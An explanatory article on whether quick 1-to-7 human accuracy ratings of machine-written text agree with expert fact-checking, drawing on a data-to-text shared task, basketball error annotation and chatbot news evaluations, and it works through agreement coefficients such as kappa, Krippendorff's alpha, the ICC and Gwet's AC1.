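# Do quick human ratings of a text's accuracy track expert fact-checking? Agreement, correlation and sample size

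## Quick accuracy ratings and the fact-check they are meant to replace

An accuracy rating is one person's quick judgement of how accurate a text is, given on a short ordered scale, such as 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Researchers who study machine-written text or online news collect these ratings because fact-checking is slow. Someone who knows the subject has to go through the text statement by statement, look each one up and write down what is wrong. A rating takes one reading and one mark on the scale. Researchers can tell whether ratings carry the same information as a fact-check only by using both on the same texts.

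In *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, Reiter and Thomson (2020) looked for a quicker way to check the accuracy of texts produced by data-to-text systems, which are programs that turn tables of data into prose. Their systems produced basketball reports from game statistics. The reports averaged about 20 factual errors each, and the most accurate one had 7. An experienced annotator could take 30 minutes to fact-check a single 300-word report. One quicker option they named was to ask people to rate a text's accuracy on a Likert-type scale, but they said researchers should use such a method only if they are confident that it has "good agreement and correlation with careful high-quality human fact-checking".

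More recent costs look similar. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid three professional annotators to check 170 chatbot answers in Japanese for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. The work took 294 person-hours, or about 35 minutes per annotator per answer, even though software had already split the answers into single claims and collected web pages to check them against. At US$7.50 per claim and 11.3 claims per answer, checking one answer cost roughly US$85.

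Many research groups now use a language model instead of people to judge texts. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found that 46% of text-generation papers from 2025 used model judges and 43% used human evaluation. Human ratings are still as important, because researchers also use them to test the model judges, as Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. If the human ratings miss factual errors, a model judge can match them closely and miss the same errors.

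### The 2020 shared task

A shared task is an open competition in which all teams get the same data and are scored in the same way. Reiter and Thomson's was unusual because it accepted procedures for human evaluators as well as computer programs. A team that entered a human procedure was supposed to specify the experimental design, the number and type of people to recruit, and the statistical analysis. The proposal pointed to a survey of current practice for all of this, *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* by van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019).

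Judging by the survey, a serious rating protocol would have included an experimental design, meaning a plan for who sees which texts and in what order. If everyone rates the systems' texts in the same order, tiredness or practice can look like a difference between systems, so van der Lee and colleagues advise shuffling the order. They also suggest a practice round with some very good and some very bad texts, so that raters can settle on how to use the scale.

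They prefer recruiting a large group of ordinary readers to recruiting a handful of experts. That advice concerns text quality in general and is less obviously right for accuracy, because a reader can find a sentence clear without knowing that the half-time score in it is wrong. (Subjects in the shared task would at least have had the game data in front of them.) A team with a definite hypothesis should write down its analysis plan before collecting any data, because small decisions made along the way, such as when to stop or whose answers to throw out, can otherwise make almost any result look significant.

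The main track did not accept ratings, however. Every entry, human or automatic, had to list the mistakes in a text, giving each one's position and a category such as "incorrect number". If a report put a Wednesday game on Monday, the correct output would be the word "Monday", its position, and the category for a wrong name. The organisers planned to match each listed mistake against their own list. A rating of 3 out of 7 has no position or category, so it could not have been matched. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, also notes that Likert ratings in general don't show which part of the text is the problem.

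Reiter and Thomson did plan an open track for ideas that didn't fit this format, which could have included a rating protocol, but nobody submitted one. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, list four teams, three of which entered only programs. The fourth, from Laval University in Canada, had one person mark errors after a program had highlighted suspicious passages. This is a faster way to do the fact-check and doesn't use a rating scale. A few more teams missed the deadline, and the paper doesn't describe their ideas.

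So the competition produced no evidence about Likert-type ratings. The results paper repeats the proposal's condition almost word for word but makes it slightly stricter, requiring a comparison with fact-checking "by multiple annotators". Neither paper gives a numerical threshold for "good".

### What a rating is, and what it is tested against

A Likert-type item is a single question that a rater answers by choosing from a short, ordered set of options. In *Evaluating COPD care assistance*, for example, three respiratory physicians scored chatbot answers about a chronic lung disease. They gave a 1 to an answer with incorrect information likely to mislead or harm, a 2 to one with minor or possible errors unlikely to cause harm, and a 3 to one with no apparent factual errors.

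This item is clearer than most, but it still mixes the number of errors with their severity. An answer with six harmless slips gets a 2, and an answer with one dangerous mistake gets a 1. A fact-checker who only counted errors would rank the second answer higher. Neither ranking is wrong, but they would disagree even if the raters were careful.

The numbers on such a scale also give only an order, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) repeats objections from earlier work that most statistical measures don't suit such data, that people find rating scales unintuitive, and that raters tend to agree poorly on them. The survey also cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used Likert scales anyway.

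A single question is also a coarse measure. Van der Lee and colleagues doubt that one rating can capture a complex quality, and recommend asking several seven-point questions about each quality. Adding the answers to five such questions gives a score from 5 to 35, while one question has only seven possible values.

The reference fact-check is a careful check of a text against evidence by qualified people. Researchers often call it the gold standard. The one behind the shared task comes from *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, by Thomson and Reiter (2020), and has three annotators mark and categorise specific errors in each text. Thomson and Reiter contrast this with asking people for an overall score, and invite other researchers to find cheaper techniques that correlate with the gold standard. Annotators can still miss errors, but how far to trust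 the gold standard is a separate question from how well ratings track it.

### Reliability, validity, correlation and agreement

If a bathroom scale always reads 5 kg low, three people who weigh 60, 70 and 80 kg will get readings of 55, 65 and 75 kg every time they step on it. The scale is perfectly reliable, meaning that repeated or parallel measurements of the same thing give the same result, even though every reading is wrong.

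Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Whether a bathroom scale is valid depends on what its owner wants from it. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, the Unofficial Google Data Science blog post that uses this example, counts a scale that is off by 5 lb as less valid than an accurate one. But the post also defines validity as the extent to which variation in the attribute causes variation in the measurement. By that definition, a constant error doesn't reduce validity, because the reading still rises by one pound for every pound gained.

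The two senses correspond to two statistics. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever their absolute levels. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is exactly 1 between the true weights and the readings. Absolute agreement measures how closely the values themselves match, and here none of them do. Without correction, the scale can be used to find out which of the three is heaviest or whether they have lost weight since March, but not to check whether someone is under a 70 kg limit.

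The same applies to accuracy ratings. If a strict rater scores every text two points lower than a lenient rater, their scores correlate perfectly. The gap doesn't matter when choosing the better of two texts, but it matters a great deal if an editor publishes nothing that scores below 5.

A fact-check usually yields a count of errors, while a quick rating is a number from 1 to 7. Researchers can correlate the two directly, and the correlation should be negative, since more errors ought to mean a lower rating. To measure absolute agreement, however, they must first decide how many errors correspond to each rating.

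A scale can also be noisy. If it reads 5 kg too high on one try and 5 kg too low on the next, the owner can average ten readings and the errors will mostly cancel. Averaging doesn't help with a scale that always reads low. Raters have the same problem when they share a systematic error, such as believing a false statement because it sounds right. Adding more raters of the same kind then only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

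Low reliability limits validity, because a measurement that is mostly noise can't track anything closely, but high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, a bathroom scale would be a poor way to measure height, even though its readings are consistent and correlate somewhat with height.

### One text or one system

The answer also depends on whether researchers compare individual texts or whole systems. At the text level, they compare each text's rating with its fact-check. At the system level, they average the ratings and the fact-check results over all the texts from each text-generation system, then compare the averages. Error annotations allow both comparisons. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), annotators marked error spans in categories close to those of the shared task, and the error counts could then be used to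 compare single outputs or whole systems.

The two levels can give different verdicts on the same ratings. Here are invented figures for two systems with three texts each:

| System | Errors found in each text | Mean errors | Rating of each text (1–7) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 20, 26 | 20 | 3, 2, 4 | 3 |
| B | 9, 15, 21 | 15 | 4, 3, 5 | 4 |

The ratings rank the two systems correctly, since System B makes fewer errors and gets the higher average rating. But they don't track the accuracy of individual texts. In both systems, the text with the most errors got the best rating. Across all six texts, the correlation between errors and ratings is about +0.14, while good ratings would give a strongly negative correlation.

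A developer who only wants to know which system to ship might still need only the average ratings, but ranking two systems correctly is weak evidence that the averages are reliable, because a coin toss would do so half the time. With three systems, the number that Reiter and Thomson used, random ratings would give the correct order one time in six.

### Three questions

Agreement among raters is the easiest thing to check because it requires no fact-check, and researchers often report it as evidence of quality. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, the accuracy ratings reached 0.647 for a single rater and 0.902 for the average of all five. Those are respectable figures for reliability, but they would be just as high if all five raters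 had overlooked the same errors.

Consistency limits how valid ratings can be, but it doesn't make them valid. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures, therefore overstates its role in writing that "the consistency of human judgments determines the validity of datasets and evaluations". The consistency of Likert ratings itself depends on the scale and the dataset. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) tested ratings of whether a summary matches its source article, and concluded that both need careful study before the ratings can be assumed reliable.

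**Do the ratings follow the fact-check?** Reiter and Thomson's condition is about this question. Answering it is the expensive part, because somebody has to fact-check a sample of the same texts the raters saw. Agreement among raters can't replace that check. A high correlation isn't enough for every purpose either, since a scale that always reads 5 kg low correlates perfectly with true weight but still gives the wrong weight.

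A correlation calculated from a handful of texts can take almost any value by chance. Among the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, only 55% stated the number of participants. In the papers that gave the figures, the median human evaluation had 4 annotators and 100 items. Reporting is still patchy. Mei and colleagues examined conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that hardly any used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how large a sample is needed to detect an effect of a given size. Data is even scarcer for comparisons with fact-checks, because each additional text takes an annotator another half hour, and usually three annotators check it.

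## What expert fact-checking produces and how far fact-checkers agree

An annotator spends half an hour on a text and produces a list of errors. Thomson and Reiter wanted this list to depend as little as possible on who made it. In 2020 they tried out their protocol on 21 computer-written basketball stories averaging 289 words.

### The basketball protocol

The researchers hired annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Applicants first had to check a story that the researchers had already annotated and find at least 70% of its known errors. *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) gives the pass mark as 14 errors out of 20. The researchers didn't set it higher because some of the known errors were matters of opinion, such as whether a team "dominated". Of the 18 applicants, 10 made no effort, 4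 fell short and 4 passed, and three of those who passed took part in the main study. These three were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball, so the experts here were knowledgeable fans.

All three checked every story. They marked each stretch of text that said something untrue, corrected it where they could, and put it in one of six categories:

- **Number:** a wrong figure, in digits or in words.
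- **Name:** a wrong person, place, team or day of the week.
- **Word:** any other wrong word, such as "out-scored" for a team that was behind.
- **Context:** a statement that is literally true but misleading. In one example, a sentence about how many points a Memphis Grizzlies player scored comes right before the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team.
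- **Not checkable:** a claim that annotators can't check, or can't check in reasonable time.
- **Other:** a last resort, mostly for nonsense.

Thomson and Reiter then merged the three lists by hand, going with the majority. They ignored trivial differences, such as whether someone had marked "Boston Celtics" or "the Boston Celtics". They also overrode annotators who had broken a written rule, for example by labelling a wrong day as a "word" error when the instructions said "name".

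Each annotator earned US$8 per story. With three annotators and Amazon's 20% fee, each story cost US$28.80, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. Thomson and Reiter also tried using five annotators, which cost more but made little difference to the results.

### What the kappa of 0.79 covers

The annotators found 418 errors in the 21 stories. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that allows for chance and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.79. This figure is about the type of error, and Thomson and Reiter calculated it after correcting the labels that broke their guidelines. The confusion table they published, which shows who chose what when annotators disagreed, gives more detail:

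| Majority's category | Errors | All three agreed | Third annotator gave another category, or none | Third annotator marked no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 18 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 9 | 21 |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 24 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For another 21 errors, no two annotators chose the same category.

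All three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors, about two thirds, but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. In 103 of the 160 cases where one annotator differed from the other two, that annotator had marked nothing rather than chosen a different category. Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases and concluded that the annotator had usually missed a real error.

The kappa of 0.79 probably leaves these misses out. Recalculating it from the published counts gives about 0.58 if "no error" counts as an answer, and about 0.80 if missing marks are excluded. So 0.79 seems to measure how well annotators agreed on the type of an error once they had noticed it. For a comparison with accuracy ratings, agreement on type matters less than agreement on whether there is an error, because a story has the same number of errors whether a mistake is labelled a wrong word or a wrong number.

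*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) gives better evidence on whether annotators find the same errors. By then the project had covered 90 stories and 1,836 errors. Four people rechecked the 796 errors on which the annotators had not agreed exactly, and at least three of the four confirmed 759 of them. If the remaining errors are all real, 98% of the 1,836 were valid. A single annotator found between 82% and 87% of the valid errors, and any two together found more than 95%.

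These figures are somewhat inflated, because three of the four people doing the rechecking were the original annotators, and an error that nobody noticed isn't on the list, so it can't count as a miss. Thomson and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by planting 355 errors in 40 reports by human writers. At least two annotators caught 94% of them. However, the planted errors were simple, such as a swapped name or a changed number, and misleading context is harder to spot.

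The protocol also gave stable averages. Thomson and Reiter report means of 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7 errors per story across three rounds, done by the same annotators over eight months. But the three text-generation systems ranked in a different order each time. One system had the most errors in the first round (21.9 per story), the fewest in the second (17.8) and the second most in the third (18.9). Each round had only 7 to 13 stories per system, all about different games, so the choice of stories probably explains more of the change in ranking than the annotators do. Even so, testing ratings against the system ranking would have given a different result from one round to the next.

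### Choices that define "accurate"

Some of this agreement exists because Thomson and Reiter had set rules in advance for what counts as an error. A rater who answers "how accurate is this text?" on a scale from 1 to 7 usually hasn't seen those rules.

Thomson and Reiter count a statement that the input data doesn't support as an error only if it is false. Suppose a system has no information about upcoming games but writes that the Suns will play next in Boston. If the Suns do play there next, the statement is not an error. Thomson and Reiter think this definition is closer to what readers want, and it lets annotators use the websites they already know. But a rater who compares the story only with the data table would mark down a correct guess that the fact-check accepts.

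To keep the work manageable, Thomson and Reiter told annotators to look at no more than four earlier games, and claims that couldn't be checked within that limit were counted as mistakes. A player's scoring average for the season so far was one such claim. This rule is reasonable for the systems being checked, which had no data on earlier games and were nearly always wrong when they wrote about them. It works less well for human writers, who may have watched the game or remember the season. In the 40 human-written reports, Thomson and colleagues found 3.25 uncheckable claims and 1.58 other errors per report. Including the uncheckable claims triples the total, though many of them may be true.

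Annotators disagreed about some words that people define differently. They occasionally disagreed about who "led" a team when one player scored 25 points and did nothing else, while a teammate had 22 points, 10 assists and 10 rebounds, although they were unanimous about most of the wrong uses of "led". They also disagreed about "frontcourt", which means two players to some fans and three to others. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary, but people who already knew what a word meant didn't look it up.

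Annotators can disagree about how many errors a sentence contains. When a story said that a player had "led the bench" although he had started the game and played badly, some counted one error and others two. In a worse case, a sentence about a player called Dwyane Dragic, who doesn't exist, gave statistics that matched nobody. Two annotators decided that it was about Goran Dragic and found 7 errors. The third decided that it was about Lou Williams and found 9, though a rater would probably just see one very bad sentence. The rule for such cases is to choose the version with the fewest errors, which makes counts easier to reproduce, but Thomson and Reiter admit that it isn't clear which version is correct.

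### Claims about the news

Most claims in a basketball match report can be checked against the game's official record. Political news has no equivalent record, and specialists agree much less about its accuracy.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) evaluated chatbot answers about politics and current events. Software split the answers into single claims, and specialists with fact-checking experience decided whether the available evidence supported each one. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.51. On other tasks in the same project, specialists reached 0.83 for what type of source an answer cited and 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral. They therefore agreed more about neutrality than about whether the evidence supported a claim, although the comparison is rough because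 the tasks used different items.

Wilde and colleagues also collected the specialists' reasoning, and they attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly people applied the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two specialists can find the same speeches and still disagree about whether they are enough to support "most states".

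The written standard didn't settle such cases, but it did have a default. Specialists were supposed to answer "false" only when clear evidence contradicted a claim, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous. Under the basketball protocol, a claim that can't be checked counts as an error, so the same vague sentence could pass one fact-check and fail the other.

Wilde and colleagues had at least two specialists label each of the about 300 claims in the test set. Because agreement was low, a more senior expert chose the final label when the specialists disagreed. Unsupported claims are much rarer than supported ones in real answers, so the researchers raised the share of unsupported claims to 20% to have enough of both.

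They then compared an AI judge's verdicts with the final labels, and the judge reached a macro F1 of 0.69. An F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of a given kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. A judge that called every claim supported would be right 80% of the time on this test set but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

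Some of the gap between 0.69 and 1 comes from the labels. Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had detected a real ambiguity, as in a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

Professional news organisations also disagree mainly about how false a statement is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and the fact-checking site PolitiFact graded statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. The two nearly always agreed that a statement was false, but their grades for how false it was correlated at only 0.45 across 109 statements. When Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection, for instance, the *Post*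 gave the claim its worst regular grade, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

I expect both results would be less extreme in a fuller dataset, because the *Post*'s database contained only false or misleading statements. That left few chances to disagree about whether something was false. The database also omitted the mildest grade, and a narrower range of grades tends to lower a correlation.

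Removing difficult cases can improve agreement. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set for detecting false claims in machine-written text, removed samples with ambiguous claims, and agreement between human annotators rose from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922. But the removed samples were also longer, with an average of 5.3 claims compared with 4.3 in the final set. A study that tests ratings on the final set therefore shows how well they work on shorter and clearer texts.

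### From a list of errors to a score

A rating is one number, so researchers who want to compare it with a fact-check have to reduce the list of errors to one number too. Thomson and Reiter illustrate their protocol with a short text about a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns. They pieced the text together from several systems' output. It is 70 words long, counting a score like "102-91" as one word, and has 12 errors:

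- The Grizzlies' record, the day and the arena are wrong.
- The text says the Grizzlies had a "strong" first half and "out-scored" the Suns 59-42. They were actually behind, 46-52. This makes four errors: two words and two numbers.
- It names the wrong top scorer and puts Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team.
- It gives a season average that nobody can easily check.
- It gets both the location and the opponent of the Suns' next game wrong.

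The table shows four ways to score this text. The severity weights are invented, with 5 points for an error that misleads readers about how this game went and 1 point for any other error. The last column counts the four first-half errors as one mistake, as a reader might.

| Score | As annotated | First half as one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 12 | 9 |
| Errors per 100 words | 17.1 | 12.9 |
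| Severity-weighted total | 36 | 21 |
| Any error at all? | Yes | Yes |

The number of errors is the simplest score, but it favours short texts. This text has 12 errors, so it looks better than the average story in the study, which had about 20.

**Errors per 100 words.** Dividing the number of errors by the text's length reverses that conclusion. The average story had about 7 errors per 100 words, and this text has 17. Thomson and Reiter considered counting the words that annotators had marked, but decided against it. Five wrong numbers in a row and one wrong five-word phrase both have five marked words, although the first is five errors and the second is one.

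Some annotation schemes weight errors by severity. In *Lets use error annotations to evaluate systems!*, Reiter describes how professional translators mark errors in machine translations as minor or major, and a formula turns the marks into an overall score. In a study of medical summaries, doctors marked each error as critical or not. Weights are probably closer to what raters have in mind, but they reintroduce judgement. Even the size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its severity. Thomson and colleagues point out that if a basketball player had 9 rebounds, writing 10 may be worse than writing 8, because reaching ten can earn a player a "double-double", a mark of a good all-round game.

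A yes-or-no score for whether a text contains any error suits uses where one false statement is enough to reject the text. It was useless for the basketball stories because all 90 contained errors, and a score that never changes can't correlate with anything. It works better for chatbots. In NewsBench, where the AI judge did the labelling, 41.1% of answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9% from Grok 4.3 had at least one false claim, so Claude was slightly better by this measure. Grok was better when measured by the average share of claims that were false, with 3.6% against 4.3%. Grok's answers contained more claims, so they had more chances to include a false one.

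So the same ratings could track one of these scores well and another badly. Which score to use depends on what the ratings are for and how the question is worded. If raters are asked about harmful errors, for example, their ratings should be compared with a severity-weighted score. Researchers should choose the score before they see the results, because one of the four will probably look better than the others by chance.

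### Testing against a disputed reference

When a rating and a fact-check disagree, the fact-check may be the one that is wrong, even if well-qualified people did it. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on topics from their own fields. Hidden among them were 143 claims with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have missed at least a quarter of the planted errors.

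The specialists were much more accurate as reviewers, reaching 90.9% on the hidden claims after three further rounds. In each round, they saw an AI checker's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label, and decided whether to change the label.

Labels this unreliable can make a good method look mediocre. Huang and colleagues ran their own AI checker on two existing datasets, and it matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the labels. After examining the disagreements, they put its accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. Some of this gain comes from the procedure, though. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it, because cases where the checker and the label are both wrong still count as correct. Researchers who rechecked only the texts where ratings and fact-checks disagree would have the same problem, so they should also recheck a random sample of the texts where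 the two agree.

When fact-checkers disagree, the effect on measured rating accuracy depends on the kind of disagreement. If they make random mistakes, even perfect ratings won't correlate perfectly with their verdicts. The professional fact-checkers in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* had an average correlation of only 0.62 with each other, so a rating that correlated at 0.6 with one of them would do about as well as a second professional. Researchers can correct for random error if they know how much there is.

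Differences in strictness are harder to deal with. Adjudication gives each claim a single label, but in cases like "most states" that label depends on how strict one senior expert is, and another expert might have chosen a different label. A rater who knows the same facts but is less strict will then look inaccurate.

Errors in the fact-checking can also make the ratings look more accurate than they are. If fact-checkers and raters believe the same plausible falsehood, their shared error raises the measured agreement.

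A low correlation is therefore much more informative for basketball stories than for political news. If ratings failed to track the basketball fact-checks across enough stories, the most likely explanation would be that the ratings were poor. For political news, with an alpha of 0.39, it would be hard to tell whether the raters had missed errors or had only used a different threshold for what counts as one. To find out, researchers need to keep each fact-checker's original labels as well as the adjudicated ones. They can then check whether the ratings do better on claims the fact-checkers agreed about, and whether they match one fact-checker about as well as another fact-checker does.

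## Measuring agreement among raters

People who give quick ratings disagree with each other, and so do fact-checkers. To measure agreement, researchers have two or more people rate the same texts and summarise how closely the ratings match in a coefficient. The score can depend more on the choice of coefficient than on the raters. In one example below, the same judgements score 0.29 on one coefficient and 0.91 on another.

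| Coefficient | Data it fits | Raters | Suits a 1-to-7 accuracy scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | Two, or an average over pairs | Only beside another coefficient |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories with no order | Two | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories with no order | Two or more | No |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal or interval) | Ordered categories or numbers | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Yes |
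| Gwet's AC1 | Categories with no order | Two or more | No |
| Gwet's AC2 | Ordered categories or numbers | Two or more | Yes, but not alone |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more | Yes, if the steps are roughly equal |

### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same rating. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008) give two reasons for this in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. First, agreement by chance depends on the number of categories. Two people who choose at random between two categories will agree half the time, but with three categories they will agree only a third of the time. Second, it depends on how common each category is. If 95% of items belong to one category and two people assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5%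 of the items.

Most other coefficients subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define the agreement expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Suppose one rater calls 70 of 100 texts accurate, another calls 60 accurate, and they give the same label to 70 texts. By chance, they would both say "accurate" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of texts and both say "inaccurate" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so the expected agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

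Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters. The observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree about a text, averaged over all texts. If two of three raters choose "accurate" and the third doesn't, one pair in three agrees. The expected agreement comes from pooling all the raters' ratings, finding each category's share of the total, squaring the shares and adding them up. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends an older coefficient called Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooled coefficients for testing reliability, because the usual question is whether other raters would give the same results. In practice, pooling makes little difference. For the 100 texts above, it gives 0.34 instead of 0.35.

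### Why unweighted kappa fails on a seven-point scale

On a seven-point scale, raters will often differ by one point. Neither kappa takes the size of the difference into account, so ratings of 6 and 7 count as much as a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 7.

Suppose three raters score six texts. Rater A gives them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Rater B gives 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5, so B is always within one point of A. Rater C gives 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the reverse of A's scores.

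| Coefficient | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.49 | −0.54 |
| Weighted kappa, squared weights | 0.83 | −1.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.84 | −0.83 |

Unweighted kappa is the same for both pairs because neither pair ever matches exactly.

Weighted kappa solves this by measuring how far apart the ratings are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

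With squared weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The average squared gap between A's and B's ratings is 1. If B's ratings were shuffled among the texts, the average would be 5.83, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5.83, or 0.83. Linear weights, where a gap of two counts twice as much as a gap of one, give only 0.49 for the same ratings. Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper used to interpret its weighted kappa.

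Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but allows any number of raters and any measure of distance. It also copes with missing ratings, which is useful when each person in a large crowd rates only a few texts. The expected disagreement is pooled, as in Fleiss' kappa. (*Counting on Consensus* equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two raters and unordered categories, but the pooling makes it nearly equal to Scott's pi instead.)

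Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates alpha for one small dataset using several distances. Four observers sorted 12 items into five categories, with 7 of the 48 possible values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the categories have no order, 0.815 if they are ranks (the ordinal distance) and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers (the interval distance).

The ordinal distance between two points on the scale depends on how often raters use each point. It is the number of ratings from one point to the other, including both ends, minus half of the ratings at the two ends. Alpha uses the square of this distance. Krippendorff's data have 9 ones, 13 twos and 10 threes, so the distance from 1 to 3 is 32 − 9.5 = 22.5.

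This gives odd results for accuracy ratings, which tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Suppose 100 ratings consist of two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, four 4s, ten 5s, forty 6s and forty 7s. The ordinal distance between 6 and 7 is 40, while the distance between 1 and 3 is only 4. After squaring, a disagreement between 6 ("accurate") and 7 ("very accurate") counts a hundred times as much as one between 1 and 3. With the interval distance, the disagreement between 1 and 3 counts four times as much as the one between 6 and 7. The interval distance treats the steps on the scale as equal, but it is probably closer to what most people who study accuracy care about. It makes sense to calculate both versions and see whether the conclusion changes.

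### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation treats ratings as numbers and asks how much of their variation comes from real differences between texts. Call the variance between texts T, the variance in how strict raters are R, and the remaining noise E. For a single rater there are two versions:

- **Consistency:** T / (T + E)
- **Absolute agreement:** T / (T + R + E)

For the mean of k raters, divide R and E by k. If T is 1, R is 0.5 and E is 1, the same ratings give four different values:

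| | One rater | Mean of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.40 | 0.77 |

For ratings of chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease, the agreement figure was also much higher for five raters than for one. Both kinds of figure are valid, but only the one-rater figure describes how reliable a single rating is.

*Counting on Consensus* lists the forms of the ICC by the codes that statistics software uses. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for one rater, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency for one rater. Replacing the final 1 with k gives the form for the average of k raters. ICC(1,1) is for designs in which different people rate each text. These designs can't separate differences in raters' strictness from noise, so those differences always lower the result.

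For a 1-to-7 accuracy scale, absolute agreement is the safer default. Consistency is enough if every rater sees every text and only the order of the texts matters. Ordinal or interval Krippendorff's alpha works well when some ratings are missing or there are many raters, and weighted kappa is fine for two raters.

### When inaccurate texts are rare

Researchers sometimes reduce the scale to a yes-or-no judgement, for example by counting anything below 5 as inaccurate. Suppose two raters judge 100 texts this way:

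| | Rater B: accurate | Rater B: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: accurate | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: inaccurate | 4 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 texts, so the observed agreement is 0.92. Each rater calls 94 texts accurate and 6 inaccurate, which makes the agreement expected by chance 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

With a different mix of texts, the two raters might still disagree on eight but agree that 46 are accurate and 46 are inaccurate. The observed agreement would still be 0.92, but the expected agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.84.

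This is often called the kappa paradox, but Artstein and Poesio show that the low value makes sense. When one category is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's "inaccurate" verdicts that the other rater confirms. In the first example, Rater A flagged six texts and Rater B confirmed two of them, or a third, which a small correction lowers to 0.29. The 92% agreement comes almost entirely from texts that neither rater flagged. In the balanced example, each rater flagged 50 texts and the other confirmed 46 of them.

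Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, instead blames the chance correction for low coefficients despite high agreement. In Gwet's example, two raters sort 125 people into "+" and "−". They agree on 118 pluses and no minuses, and disagree about the other seven people. The observed agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive.

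Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, starts from the idea that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. A guesser picks either category with equal probability, so a guess leads to agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two categories. If p is the share of ratings in one category, the estimated probability of a guess is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when almost everything falls in one category. Half of that gives the expected agreement:

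expected agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

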